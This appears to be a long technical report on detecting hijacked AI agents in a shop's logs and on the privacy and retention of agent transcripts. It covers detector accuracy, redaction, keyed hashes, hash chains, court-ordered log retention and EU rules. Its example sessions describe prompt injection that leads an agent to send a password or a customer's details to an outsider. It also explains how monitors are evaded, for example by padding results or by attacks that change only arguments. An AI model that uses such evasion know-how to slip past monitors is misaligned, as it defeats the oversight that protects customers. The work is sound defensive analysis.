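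Even a good second check might leave the shop with mostly false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates general security alerts. The agent kept 97.1% of the true alerts and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. If it did as well on the shop's alarms, about 7 true and 2,850 false ones would remain each day. For half of the remaining alarms to be real, the agent would have to reject 99.93% of the false ones.

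The two checks may also make the same mistakes. Suppose the second check, used alone, would flag 3.8% of harmless sessions, the rate Abbasi and colleagues measured on one benchmark for a monitor using Claude Sonnet 5.5. About 410 of the 10,700 false alarms would remain if its mistakes were independent of the filter's, and about 3,800 would remain if all its mistakes were on sessions the filter had already flagged. The true number is probably in between, because different models often flag the same sessions.

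Abbasi and colleagues ran the same monitor with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and with Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta. The two models' decisions agreed with a kappa of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa also counts cases where both models were right, so it does not directly measure shared mistakes. But a kappa this high is a good reason not to multiply the two error rates as if they were independent.

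The second check is more useful if it has evidence the first lacked. At Uber, removing the second model's access to source code lowered recall from 67% to 57%. The shop could similarly check an alarm against its firewall's records.

### Grouping alarms by session

Session A could set off separate alarms for a new tool, a sensitive call after untrusted text and a password in an outgoing request. An analyst who receives them as one case has less to read and can see how they are related. The shop could also group alarms from different sessions by cause, so that an analyst can clear 300 false alarms triggered by a new tool with one decision.

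Longer sessions are more likely to contain a false alarm, because grouping calls into sessions does not make the individual checks more accurate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of calls, and its mistakes are independent, a session with six calls has a 6% chance of at least one false alarm, while a coding session with 300 calls has a 95% chance. So the shop should not treat every session with a flagged call as an attack, and should require stronger evidence for longer sessions.

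Different kinds of evidence are more convincing together than more evidence of the same kind. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a detector for ordinary attacks on companies, not for hijacked agents. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. The share was 72.9% for alerts about an attacker's first entry and 81.0% for alerts about later activity, when there was usually more evidence to compare.

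### Matching the response to the evidence

The shop also has to decide how to respond to alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It analyses policies that use waiting times to decide when to respond.

The base-rate formula shows how much evidence the shop needs before it acts. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by R / F, which is 0.769 / 0.107, or about 7.2. One alarm raises the chance that a session is compromised from 0.01% to 0.07%. If further signals were equally strong and independent, a total of two would raise it to 0.5%, three to 3.6%, four to 21% and five to 66%. Signals from the same session usually overlap, so the shop would need more of them, or stronger ones.

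A weak signal should therefore have a cheap response that is easy to undo:

| Evidence | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| One unusual argument | Record it for later comparison | Almost nothing |
| Several different signals in one session | Send the session to an analyst | A few minutes of work |
| A call to `http_post` soon after the agent read a ticket | Hold the call until a person approves it | A delayed task |
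| A known password in an outgoing call | Block the call and pause the agent | A customer waits for a reply |
| Someone uses a planted credential | Pause the agent and revoke the credentials it could have read | Other programs that use those credentials may stop working |

Waiting for more evidence also gives data time to leak. Li and colleagues found that by the time Uber's detector reported an exposed credential, the credential had often already left the company. The shop can avoid this by holding a suspicious `http_post` call for a few minutes, even if it isn't sure that the session is an attack.

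If the shop paused its agent after every alarm from the original detector, it would interrupt more than a tenth of its harmless sessions. An attacker could also cause pauses by sending tickets full of suspicious text. The shop should therefore normally pause only the affected session so that other customers still get replies.

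## How much detection is lost when logs are redacted or hold no content?

The detector that would give the shop about 10,700 false alarms a day uses the arguments and results of every tool call. If the shop logged only metadata, the detector would lose both. How much worse it would perform depends mainly on whether an attack changes which tools the agent calls or only the text those tools receive and return.

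### The same sessions as metadata and as content

Zavrak trained some detectors on the metadata of sessions and others on the content of the same sessions. The main collection, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as setting alarms, managing files and querying databases.

For each tool call, the metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of the result and a number between 0 and 1 computed by hashing the arguments. The content consisted of an embedding of the arguments and an embedding of the result. Several detectors were graph networks, neural networks that link each call to its neighbours and to later calls that reuse its data. No task appeared in both the training and test sessions.

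| Detector | Input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Metadata | 0.640 |
| Graph network | Content | 0.917 |
| Neural network without links between calls | Content | 0.896 |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | Content | 0.917 |
| Tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees | Content | 0.975 |

The metadata detector scored 0.640, only somewhat better than guessing. Its score varied a lot between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106. Zavrak lists the 0.640 under two kinds of graph network, but the lower-scoring kind still reached 0.891 on content, so the gap is at least 0.25 either way. On content, the simple models matched or beat the graph networks, so the text was more useful than the links between calls.

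Content was less useful on a second collection, ATBench, where the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.784. ATBench has 999 sessions, about half of them attacked. The sessions typically had only two or three calls, and many of the attacks were subtle. Zavrak reports no metadata result for ATBench, so the gap there between detection with content and detection with metadata is unknown.

Even on RAS-Eval, the graph network was worse at detecting attacks that changed only arguments. In one run, it caught 36.8% of them (21 of 57), compared with 82% of attacks that changed only results and 87% of those that changed both. With so few sessions, the true rate for argument-only attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 50%. Replacing one file path or address with another barely changes the embedding of the arguments. In session B, the only sign of trouble is the recipient's address, so a detector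 like this one could miss it even with the full text.

### Tasks shared between training and test

When Zavrak instead assigned sessions to the training and test sets at random, the AUROC on metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898. Sessions from the same task could then appear in both sets, so the detector could do well by recognising the task.

If most refund sessions in a collection are attacked and most delivery sessions are harmless, a detector can score well by flagging every session that uses a refund tool. Such a detector has learned nothing about attacks and won't help with a task it has never seen. Metadata makes this shortcut easy, because tool names and result lengths often identify the task. Content detectors gained less from the random split than metadata detectors did, rising from 0.891 to 0.992.

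*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found a similar effect using steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. It tested a program that only memorised, for each tool name, whether most of the calls in the training data were unsafe. The program's F1 was 0.901 when the training and test data covered the same fields of work, and 0.495 on a field it had not seen. Only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that also appeared in another field.

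*DriftNet* (2026), a later paper on detecting hijacked agents, uses different tasks for training and testing for this reason. But sharing tasks does not always inflate scores. Abbasi and colleagues used a collection called AgentDrift to train a detector only on how many times an agent called each tool. It scored 0.777 when training and test shared tasks and 0.788 when the test tasks were new. Sharing tasks probably made little difference because all the tasks in one field use the same set of tools.

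The shop's agent does the same few tasks every day, so a detector has an advantage if it learns what those tasks normally look like. But it may instead learn which tasks the attacks happened to use in the training data. Before buying a detector that needs only metadata, the shop should ask the vendor whether it was tested on tasks that were absent from training.

### Attacks that add calls

RAS-Eval does not support Zavrak's broad conclusion that metadata is insufficient whatever the detector's design. Its attackers substituted arguments, falsified results or, in 82% of cases, did both. These attacks mostly leave the choice and order of tools unchanged, so they leave little trace in metadata. Session B fits this pattern, but session A contains two unusual calls.

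Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on recorded AgentDojo sessions and on *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection in which every successful attack makes the agent take at least one action for the attacker. Some detectors received only tool names, the number of arguments and the length of results. One of these also used the order of the calls.

| Collection | What the attacks change | AUROC on metadata | AUROC on content |
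|---|---|---|---|
| RAS-Eval (Zavrak) | Mostly arguments and results | 0.640 | 0.891–0.975 |
| AgentDrift (Abbasi and colleagues) | The agent's actions | 0.830–0.936 | 0.998–0.999 |
| AgentDojo (Abbasi and colleagues) | The agent's actions | 0.741–0.840 | 0.956–0.996 |

Metadata was much more useful when the attacks changed the agent's actions. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the collections and detectors also differ in other ways.

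Content probably helps detection less than the table suggests. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless sessions came from eight. A content detector might have recognised that model's way of writing. Zavrak checked that metadata did not identify the model, but could not rule out that content did.

AgentDojo has a more obvious flaw. Abbasi and colleagues found that 99.6% of the compromised sessions contained at least one of five fixed attack phrases, and no harmless session did. A search for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998 but would miss an attacker who used different words. In AgentDrift, the software that generated the sessions left characteristic wording in each category.

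Tests can also overstate how well metadata reveals attacks. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which four numbers about each step, including the length of the prompt, separated attacked from clean text perfectly. But one of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, and no defender would have the clean version. The metadata detectors on AgentDrift relied heavily on the length of results, which an attacker can change. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the text carrying each attack, recall fell from 77% to 3% for one detector and from 68% to zero for the detector that read calls in order.

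Masking tool names, as Claude Code does for some tools by default, makes metadata much less useful. Hiding every name lowered the AUROC of the detector that read calls in order from 0.936 to 0.674. A version trained with some names missing reached 0.794.

### A log without tool results

The shop could also keep only part of the text. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's tool calls serves the user's request. The model reads the request and the calls, including their arguments, but not the results. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, it was 0.856 and 0.817, respectively.

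Unlike the other detectors, AlignmentCheck was not trained on either collection. However, Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate it, so its score there may be somewhat inflated. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, all scored between 0.47 and 0.52, including those that read the full text.

Leaving tool results out of the log would remove the customer records that `read_customer` returns and the password that `read_config` returns. The password would still appear in the arguments of `http_post`, so the shop would have to redact those arguments. The shop would also have to give AlignmentCheck the owner's instructions to check against, because the support agent's request arrives in a ticket, which an attacker may have written.

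### Tests before and after redaction

All these tests compare detectors that receive different kinds of input. Measuring how much detection is lost to redaction would require running the same detector on the same agent logs before and after redaction and comparing how many attacks it missed. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this with a redactor in ordinary use.

Abbasi and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of redaction when they investigated why their content detector did so well on AgentDrift. They masked details such as companies and contacts, anonymised names and removed digits. None of these changes moved the AUROC by more than 0.001. However, the detector was probably relying on the generator's characteristic wording, which the masking left in place, so the result is weak evidence that attacks can still be detected in redacted logs.

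The other before-and-after tests concern faults instead of attacks. Xu and colleagues found that their diagnostic program could no longer detect any of 60 customer mix-ups after redaction. They also ran it on an export with only metadata, where it still found 115 of 120 structural faults, such as reading only part of a file, but none of the mix-ups. Session B resembles the mix-ups because detecting it requires comparing two people's details.

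*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five language models on several versions of the same 312 simulated traces, 216 of which contained a fault. The models had to determine whether each trace contained a fault and, if so, which step had caused it.

| Version of the trace | F1 for detecting a fault | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Text replaced with a generic marker | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
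| Only event types, outcomes and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

The models could still detect most faults because each faulty workflow ended with a failed check that the trace recorded. Hijackings rarely produce such a failure. Session A ends with a reply to the customer and no errors, so these detection scores probably don't apply to it. The difficulty of finding the cause is more likely to apply. An analyst investigating session A would see that `http_post` had run but, if the agent had read several tickets, not which one contained the instructions.

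Redaction may do little harm when a task doesn't depend on the hidden values. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a conversation. The method's accuracy hardly changed when names and email addresses were replaced with markers.

Researchers have tested how redaction affects detection in older kinds of log, but that test is missing for agent logs. In *Evaluating the Utility of Anonymized Network Traces for Intrusion Detection*, Lakkaraju and Slagell (2007) anonymised different fields in network records and measured how an intrusion detector's alerts changed. The shop could do the same with its own sessions by adding staged attacks and running its detector on the logs before and after redaction.

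### What each form of log can show

Until someone publishes such a test, the shop can work out which signals survive in each form of log. In the table, metadata is assumed to include real tool names. In the logs with markers or hashes, the redactor replaces passwords, email addresses, web addresses and customer numbers but leaves ordinary text readable.

| Signal | Metadata only | Typed markers | Keyed hashes | Full content |
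|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool the agent has never used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sensitive call soon after untrusted text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden instructions in a ticket | No | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| A new web address or recipient | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A password copied from a result into an outgoing call | No | Only that both contain a password | Yes, if copied unchanged | Yes |
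| A reply to someone other than the customer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lookups of customers 4417, 4418 and 4419 | Three lookups | Three lookups | Three different customers | Three consecutive numbers |
| **Session A** | Flagged, but not what was sent | Flagged, with a database password sent | Flagged, with the password just read | Flagged, with the password itself |
| **Session B** | Missed | Missed | Flagged, if the detector compares addresses | Flagged, if the detector compares addresses |

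Metadata is enough to flag session A but not session B. For session A, more text mainly helps the analyst understand the damage. Typed markers don't help with session B, because they replace both the customer's address and the outsider's address with `[EMAIL]`.

Keyed hashes let the detector compare the addresses without having access to them. When `read_customer` returns the customer's record, the redactor converts the email address to lower case, removes stray spaces and computes a tag, such as `[EMAIL:7c1e90b2]`. It does the same with the recipient of `send_reply`. In a normal session, the recipient's tag is also `7c1e90b2`. In session B it is different, such as `d35a08f4`, so the detector flags the session.

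This simple comparison may work better than a detector that reads everything. Zavrak's graph network received the full arguments but still missed most attacks that changed only the arguments, because it had no rule for what they should match.

The comparison needs only tags from the same session, so the shop could use a new key for each session, as SlotGuard does, to make customers harder to follow between sessions. But the detector could no longer notice that 50 sessions had sent replies to the same outsider. New keys also don't always prevent traces from being linked. Xu and colleagues tested whether a program could tell which traces shared a customer and input data. With one key for all traces, it did so perfectly in all three workflows. With a new key for each trace, its AUROC was 0.50, 0.88 and 0.96, since other details still matched.

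### Running the detector before the redactor

The shop can avoid much of this loss by running the detector on the raw text and redacting afterwards. The detector would run in the harness, or in a collector that the shop controls, and record a score, the rule or signal behind it, and the number of the suspicious step. Only the redacted log and these findings would then go to the SIEM and the log vendor.

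Xu and colleagues tested a similar approach for faults. Their exporter compared the records with the request while it still had the original identifiers, then reported only the outcome, for example that none of the records belonged to the requested customer. With these reports, their diagnostic program repaired all 210 faults, as it had with the full traces. Their identifier-matching programs could not pick out the requested customer in any of the 240 runs.

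A second program, written independently, repaired 39 of 42 faults using the exported comparisons and all 42 using keyed pseudonyms, which work like keyed hashes. In one of the three failures, the export showed that two sums of money differed but not that they came from different transactions, so the program could not narrow the options to one repair. Whoever sets up the exporter has to decide in advance which comparisons will matter.

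A score is also hard to check. Most of the shop's alarms will be false, and an analyst cannot dismiss one from a score of 0.93 alone. The step number and the redacted text around it would help. If a language model writes an explanation for each alarm, the redactor has to process the explanation too, because it might quote the password.

If an organization deletes the raw text of its logs after scoring it, it can't run a better detector on that text later. A signal that nobody was looking for at the time may be permanently lost.

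### What embeddings and metadata give away

Exporting embeddings instead of text would give the shop all that Zavrak's detectors needed, but it wouldn't redact the tickets. An embedding looks like an unreadable list of 384 numbers, yet a thief may be able to recover the text from it. Similar texts get similar numbers, so a thief with the same embedding model can guess a sentence, compute its embedding and see how close it is to the stolen one. Hashes don't reveal whether a wrong guess is close. A thief could also train a model to turn embeddings back into text, using sentences whose embeddings they had computed themselves. Neither method is certain to recover every word, and long texts are harder, but the shop should protect the embeddings as carefully as the tickets.

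Metadata can also reveal private facts. If the shop's agent had a tool called `close_account_deceased`, its name next to a customer's identity would be enough to show that somebody had died.

An agent's choices can reveal what its user wants, even if it sends no private text. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, built a website that offered visiting agents a choice of links on different subjects. An agent researching why influenza can be more dangerous than COVID-19 for children might choose a link on biological mechanisms, then one on immune response. From a series of such choices, the researchers reconstructed the concepts in users' questions with an average F1 of 0.89 and users' profiles with an F1 of 0.80. Four existing defences for agents made almost no difference.

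Someone reading a log can't offer the agent new links, so they would probably learn less than the website did. But a log of every page an agent opens contains the same kind of evidence, and the reader can study months of it at once.

Sizes and counts can also identify people. Xu and colleagues gave an attacker a list of how many records each customer had. The attacker could single out the requested customer in 97 of 240 runs under each of the 15 forms of export, including metadata only. At the shop, the size of the `read_customer` result grows with the number of orders, so someone who knew that a business customer had placed unusually many orders could recognise that customer's sessions.

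Removing seven counters from the export with comparisons stopped this attack, and the original diagnostic program still repaired every fault. The shop could also group sizes into a few broad bands, so a request for 10,000 tickets would still stand out but most customers would look alike.

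## Who should be able to read full transcripts, and for how long?

A detector may need the raw text for only a few seconds, but the company still has to decide whether to keep it afterwards. Investigators tend to want complete records kept for a long time, while privacy advocates and many security engineers want companies to keep as little as they can.

### Reasons to keep everything

Investigators don't know in advance which details will matter, and with a redacted transcript they can answer only the questions that somebody foresaw when setting up the redactor. Suppose the shop learns in May that an outsider received a customer's details in January, in session B. Metadata from January would show an ordinary reply. The full transcript would show whose details went out, which ticket prompted the reply and whether the same person had sent other tickets.

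Compromises can also take months to surface. The earliest breaches Anthropic found in its old test transcripts were about three months old, so deleting transcripts after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries warned in guidance on event logging that finding an intrusion can take up to 18 months and that default retention periods are often too short. That guidance covers computer systems in general, but nothing suggests that people notice hijacked agents sooner.

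Keeping old transcripts also lets a company run a new detector on past sessions. Transcripts can incriminate an agent, but they can also clear it, for instance when a customer wrongly accuses the shop of leaking an address.

### Reasons to keep little

Thieves can steal stored transcripts, as the Dragos experiment showed with prompts. Employees can also misuse them, and courts can demand them. At 100,000 sessions a day, the shop would hold 3 million transcripts if it kept each one for 30 days and 36.5 million if it kept each one for a year. Almost all would record harmless sessions, and a single break-in could expose all of them.

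A court can also make private conversations public. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. British Columbia and others are suing OpenAI, which in 2025 had closed an account attributed to the killer without telling the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge ordered most of the killer's ChatGPT conversations onto the public court record. She let OpenAI withhold only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name. She rejected arguments for secrecy based on a Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia.

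Investigators could cite the same case. A central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who claimed to be a minor and described mental health problems, and nobody could check that without the conversations.

The chance that an old transcript contains an undiscovered attack probably falls with time, because people find some attacks and stolen passwords expire. The harm from someone stealing the transcript falls much more slowly, because customer 4417 may live at the same address for years. This favours keeping transcripts for a limited period, though it doesn't settle how long that should be.

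### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court may stop a company from deleting text that it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's free, individual and team accounts, as well as the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. It did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education customers, or API customers with Zero Data Retention. If the shop's agent had used the API that summer without Zero Data Retention, OpenAI would have had to keep any customer address the agent sent.

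The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new records as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the records it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It must also continue to keep records from accounts linked to websites the publishers named.

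The two sides also fought over how much of this text the publishers could see. The publishers first asked for 120 million logs. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI offered 20 million, estimated that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks, and argued that 99.99% of the requested transcripts were irrelevant to the case. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the publishers' works.

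Judge Wang rejected that proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that even conversations without any copied text could show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers, which matters for OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but found that three measures protected it well enough: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order limiting the use of the material. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

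OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order for the 20 million logs after masking private information. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, kept deleting after the court had told it to stop, and redacted the sample so heavily that it became "unusable". *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI denied violating the order. On 2 November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling on the case without a full trial.

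Willison argued in 2025 that the order to keep logs put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because API customers might move to providers that no court had forced to override their retention promises. But another provider could receive a similar order at any time. OpenAI points out that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different lawsuit.

### What model providers keep

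OpenAI published these terms in 2025. Each of the first three has an exception for text that the law requires it to keep.

| Service | Who controls how long text is kept | When OpenAI removes it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Within 30 days after the user deletes the chat |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators | Within 30 days after deletion |
| API | The customer, for text stored to keep an application running | After 30 days, for OpenAI's own logs |
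| API with Zero Data Retention | Nobody, because OpenAI stores no text | Not applicable |

The 30-day period works differently across the rows. Text in the API's logs is deleted automatically, but a chat can stay for years if the user never deletes it.

Other providers set different retention periods. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API allowed it to keep prompts and replies for 55 days to look for abuse. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if the consumers let it train models on the chats, and for 30 days otherwise. Providers revise these terms often, so the shop should rely on its current contract.

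Even if every provider on the route honours Zero Data Retention, the shop's own log contains the conversation. A provider that has stored nothing also can't help the shop investigate an attack, so the shop has more reason to keep a good record itself.

### Three levels of access

The shop could split the log into three levels, each with its own readers and time limit. The periods below are one reasonable choice for this example.

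| Level | Who can read it | Kept for | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Engineers and security analysts | 18 months | Finding which sessions used a tool or failed in an unusual way |
| Redacted text with keyed hashes | Security analysts | 6 months | Investigating alarms and comparing recipients |
| Encrypted raw text | Nobody, without a recorded reason and a second person's approval | 30 days, or longer for sessions under investigation | Finding out exactly what leaked |

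Eighteen months matches the longest delays in discovery that CISA and its partners warned about. Six months would have covered the delay in Anthropic's case with some margin. The raw text has the shortest limit because it would do the most damage if stolen.

An investigator who needs raw text would name the case and the sessions, and get access to only those sessions for a day or two. A dishonest investigator could still invent a reason, so someone outside the security team should review the requests. The review can't undo a privacy breach, but it makes casual browsing risky for the person doing it.

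When an analyst confirms that session A looks like an attack, the shop keeps the session's raw text until the investigation ends. It shouldn't do this automatically for every alarm, because with the detector that flagged 10.7% of harmless sessions, it would keep more than a tenth of all its transcripts.

If the shop discovers session B after two months, the raw text will be gone. The analyst could still see from the keyed hashes that the reply went to someone other than the customer, and could identify the customer with the hash key. But if the redactor had missed nothing, the analyst would have to check the customer database to find the address that the agent disclosed.

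Claude Code already supports some of this. Administrators can send metrics and logs to different stores and fix the destinations so that developers can't redirect the records. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could still redirect one kind of record by setting a separate address for it. Fixing the destination controls only where the records go, so the company still has to choose the settings for what they contain.

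### Erasing a session by deleting its key

Deleting a transcript is harder than it sounds, because copies may exist in backups, in the SIEM and at the log vendor. If the shop encrypts each session with its own key, it can make all of those copies unreadable by deleting one small value:

1. When a session starts, a key service creates a random 256-bit key for it.
2. The harness encrypts the session's text with this key before sending it to the log store.
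3. The store, its backups and the vendor receive only encrypted text. The key stays in the key service.
4. When an investigator has permission to read the session, the key service records the request and decrypts the text.
5. After 30 days, the key service deletes the key.

The encrypted text may survive in a backup for years, but it is unreadable without the key. At 32 bytes each, a month's keys for 3 million sessions take up only 96 megabytes.

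The method works only if every copy of the key is deleted. Someone could restore a deleted key from a backup of the key service, so those backups also need to be deleted soon after they are made. The keys also have to be random, because if the shop calculated each one from a master key and the session number, anyone with the master key could recalculate it after it was deleted.

Many systems encrypt each session key with a master key and store it next to the text. Deleting the session key from the main store then achieves little, because a backup still contains the text and the encrypted session key, which the master key can decrypt. The shop should store session keys separately from the text, or use a new master key each day and destroy that as well.

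Deleting a key doesn't affect text that someone has already decrypted, such as a file an investigator exported, or the copies held by the model provider and the attacker. The shop would still have to change the database password from session A.

A key for each session is also awkward when a customer asks the shop to erase their data. The shop first has to find every session in which that customer appears. If the agent handled two customers' tickets in one session, deleting that session's key erases the data of both.

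### A log that still verifies after deletion

An attacker who has broken into the shop's systems may want to delete or rewrite the log. The shop can detect this with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before it. In a simple chain, deleting any text would break the calculation, so the shop couldn't tell a routine deletion from tampering. A small change to the design fixes this. For each entry i, the harness calculates two hashes:

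cᵢ = SHA-256(saltᵢ ‖ textᵢ)

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ metadataᵢ ‖ cᵢ)

The salt is a random 32-byte value, new for each entry, and ‖ joins the parts. The first hash, c, represents the text. The second, h, links the entry to the previous one. These are the last three entries of session A, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Metadata | Text that the shop will delete | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
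| 4 | `read_config`, 14:02:09 | The database address, and a salt | `a91c` | `5d20` |
| 5 | `http_post`, 14:02:12 | The arguments with the address, and a salt | `07fe` | `c3b8` |
| 6 | `send_reply`, 14:02:20 | The reply, and a salt | `e642` | `19aa` |

To check entry 5, an auditor hashes `5d20`, the metadata and `07fe` together, and should get `c3b8`. This calculation doesn't use the text or the salt, so the shop can delete both and the chain will still verify as long as the shop keeps `07fe`. While the text and salt exist, the auditor can also hash them together to confirm that the result is `07fe`.

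If an attacker changes `http_post` to `draft_reply` in entry 5, the entry's recomputed hash no longer matches the stored `c3b8`. If the attacker replaces `c3b8` with the new hash, entry 6 fails verification, because its hash depended on the old value. Removing entry 5 also makes entry 6 fail.

If the hash of a deleted text includes a random salt that nobody has kept, readers can't recover the text by hashing guesses, as they could with a plain hash of a customer number. The shop must therefore delete the salt along with the text. The easiest way is to encrypt both with the session's key, so that deleting the key erases them.

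An attacker who controls the whole log could change one entry and recalculate every hash after it. To catch this, the shop can send the latest h every few minutes to a separate system that the attacker can't alter. If someone then changed an earlier entry, the recalculated h wouldn't match the saved copy. Entries written since the last copy would remain unprotected.

The chain can't show why text is missing. Each time the shop deletes something, it should add an entry listing the rule it followed and the sessions affected, so that only gaps without an entry need explaining. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. It would have preserved the misleading commands that some of OpenAI's agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack.

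Metadata is part of the calculation, so the shop can't remove it from the middle of the chain and should keep customers' names and addresses out of it. After 18 months, the shop can drop the oldest entries as a block and keep the block's last h as the new starting point.

### What the law and official guidance require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), these events concern risks and major modifications, monitoring after the product goes on sale, and everyday operation. A customer-support agent like the shop's probably isn't a high-risk system.

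Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The article's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, allows other laws to set a different period, particularly "Union law on the protection of personal data". Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

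These duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act partly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready in time. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules.

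The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to any log that contains personal data. Article 5 limits that data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and lets organisations keep it in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary". The article sets no fixed period, so the shop would have to justify its own. Catching intruders is a legitimate purpose, but the chance that data might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep every customer's address for years.

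The two laws conflict less than they seem to. Article 12 requires logs of events rather than full transcripts, so a company may be able to meet much of its duty with metadata and redacted text. It is unclear how much text regulators will expect agent logs to contain, because nobody has yet had to comply.

For agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the protocol's *Logging* (2026) flatly bans credentials, secrets, personal identifying information and internal details that could help an attacker from log messages. But this rule covers only the log messages that a tool server sends to the agent's software through the protocol. If `read_config` returns a password in a tool result, the rule doesn't stop the harness from writing that result to its own log.

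The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 also deprecates the feature, so new software should not use it, and a later version may remove it after at least a year. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* argues that ordinary error output and OpenTelemetry already do the job better. Developers who switch to OpenTelemetry will find warnings about sensitive fields, but MCP's flat prohibition will no longer apply to their records.

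OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for programmers, advises them in its *Logging Cheat Sheet* to keep passwords, access tokens, encryption keys and database connection strings out of logs. The advice was written for ordinary applications, whose programmers choose what to log. An agent's harness logs whatever the model reads, so following the advice requires a redactor as well as careful programmers.

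### Studying usage without reading conversations

Many people who want transcripts don't need to see any particular one. The shop's managers might want to know what customers complain about most. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built a system called Clio at Anthropic to answer questions like this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, and finally checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups without opening the conversations.

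The researchers tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. They also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, whose conversations looked harmless individually but formed an obvious group.

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to leave out details, which they may sometimes fail to do. *Urania*, a 2025 system from researchers at Google, adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published results. The limit requires random noise, which makes the groups less precise. OpenAI took a simpler approach for its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, in which software sorted messages into fixed categories and no researcher read them.

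These methods could replace much of the everyday reading of transcripts at the shop. They are poorly suited to catching a single hijacked agent, though, because they protect people by hiding anything that appears in only a few conversations. If one customer's details went to an outsider, as in session B, Clio would either group that session with thousands of ordinary replies or discard it because its group was too small.
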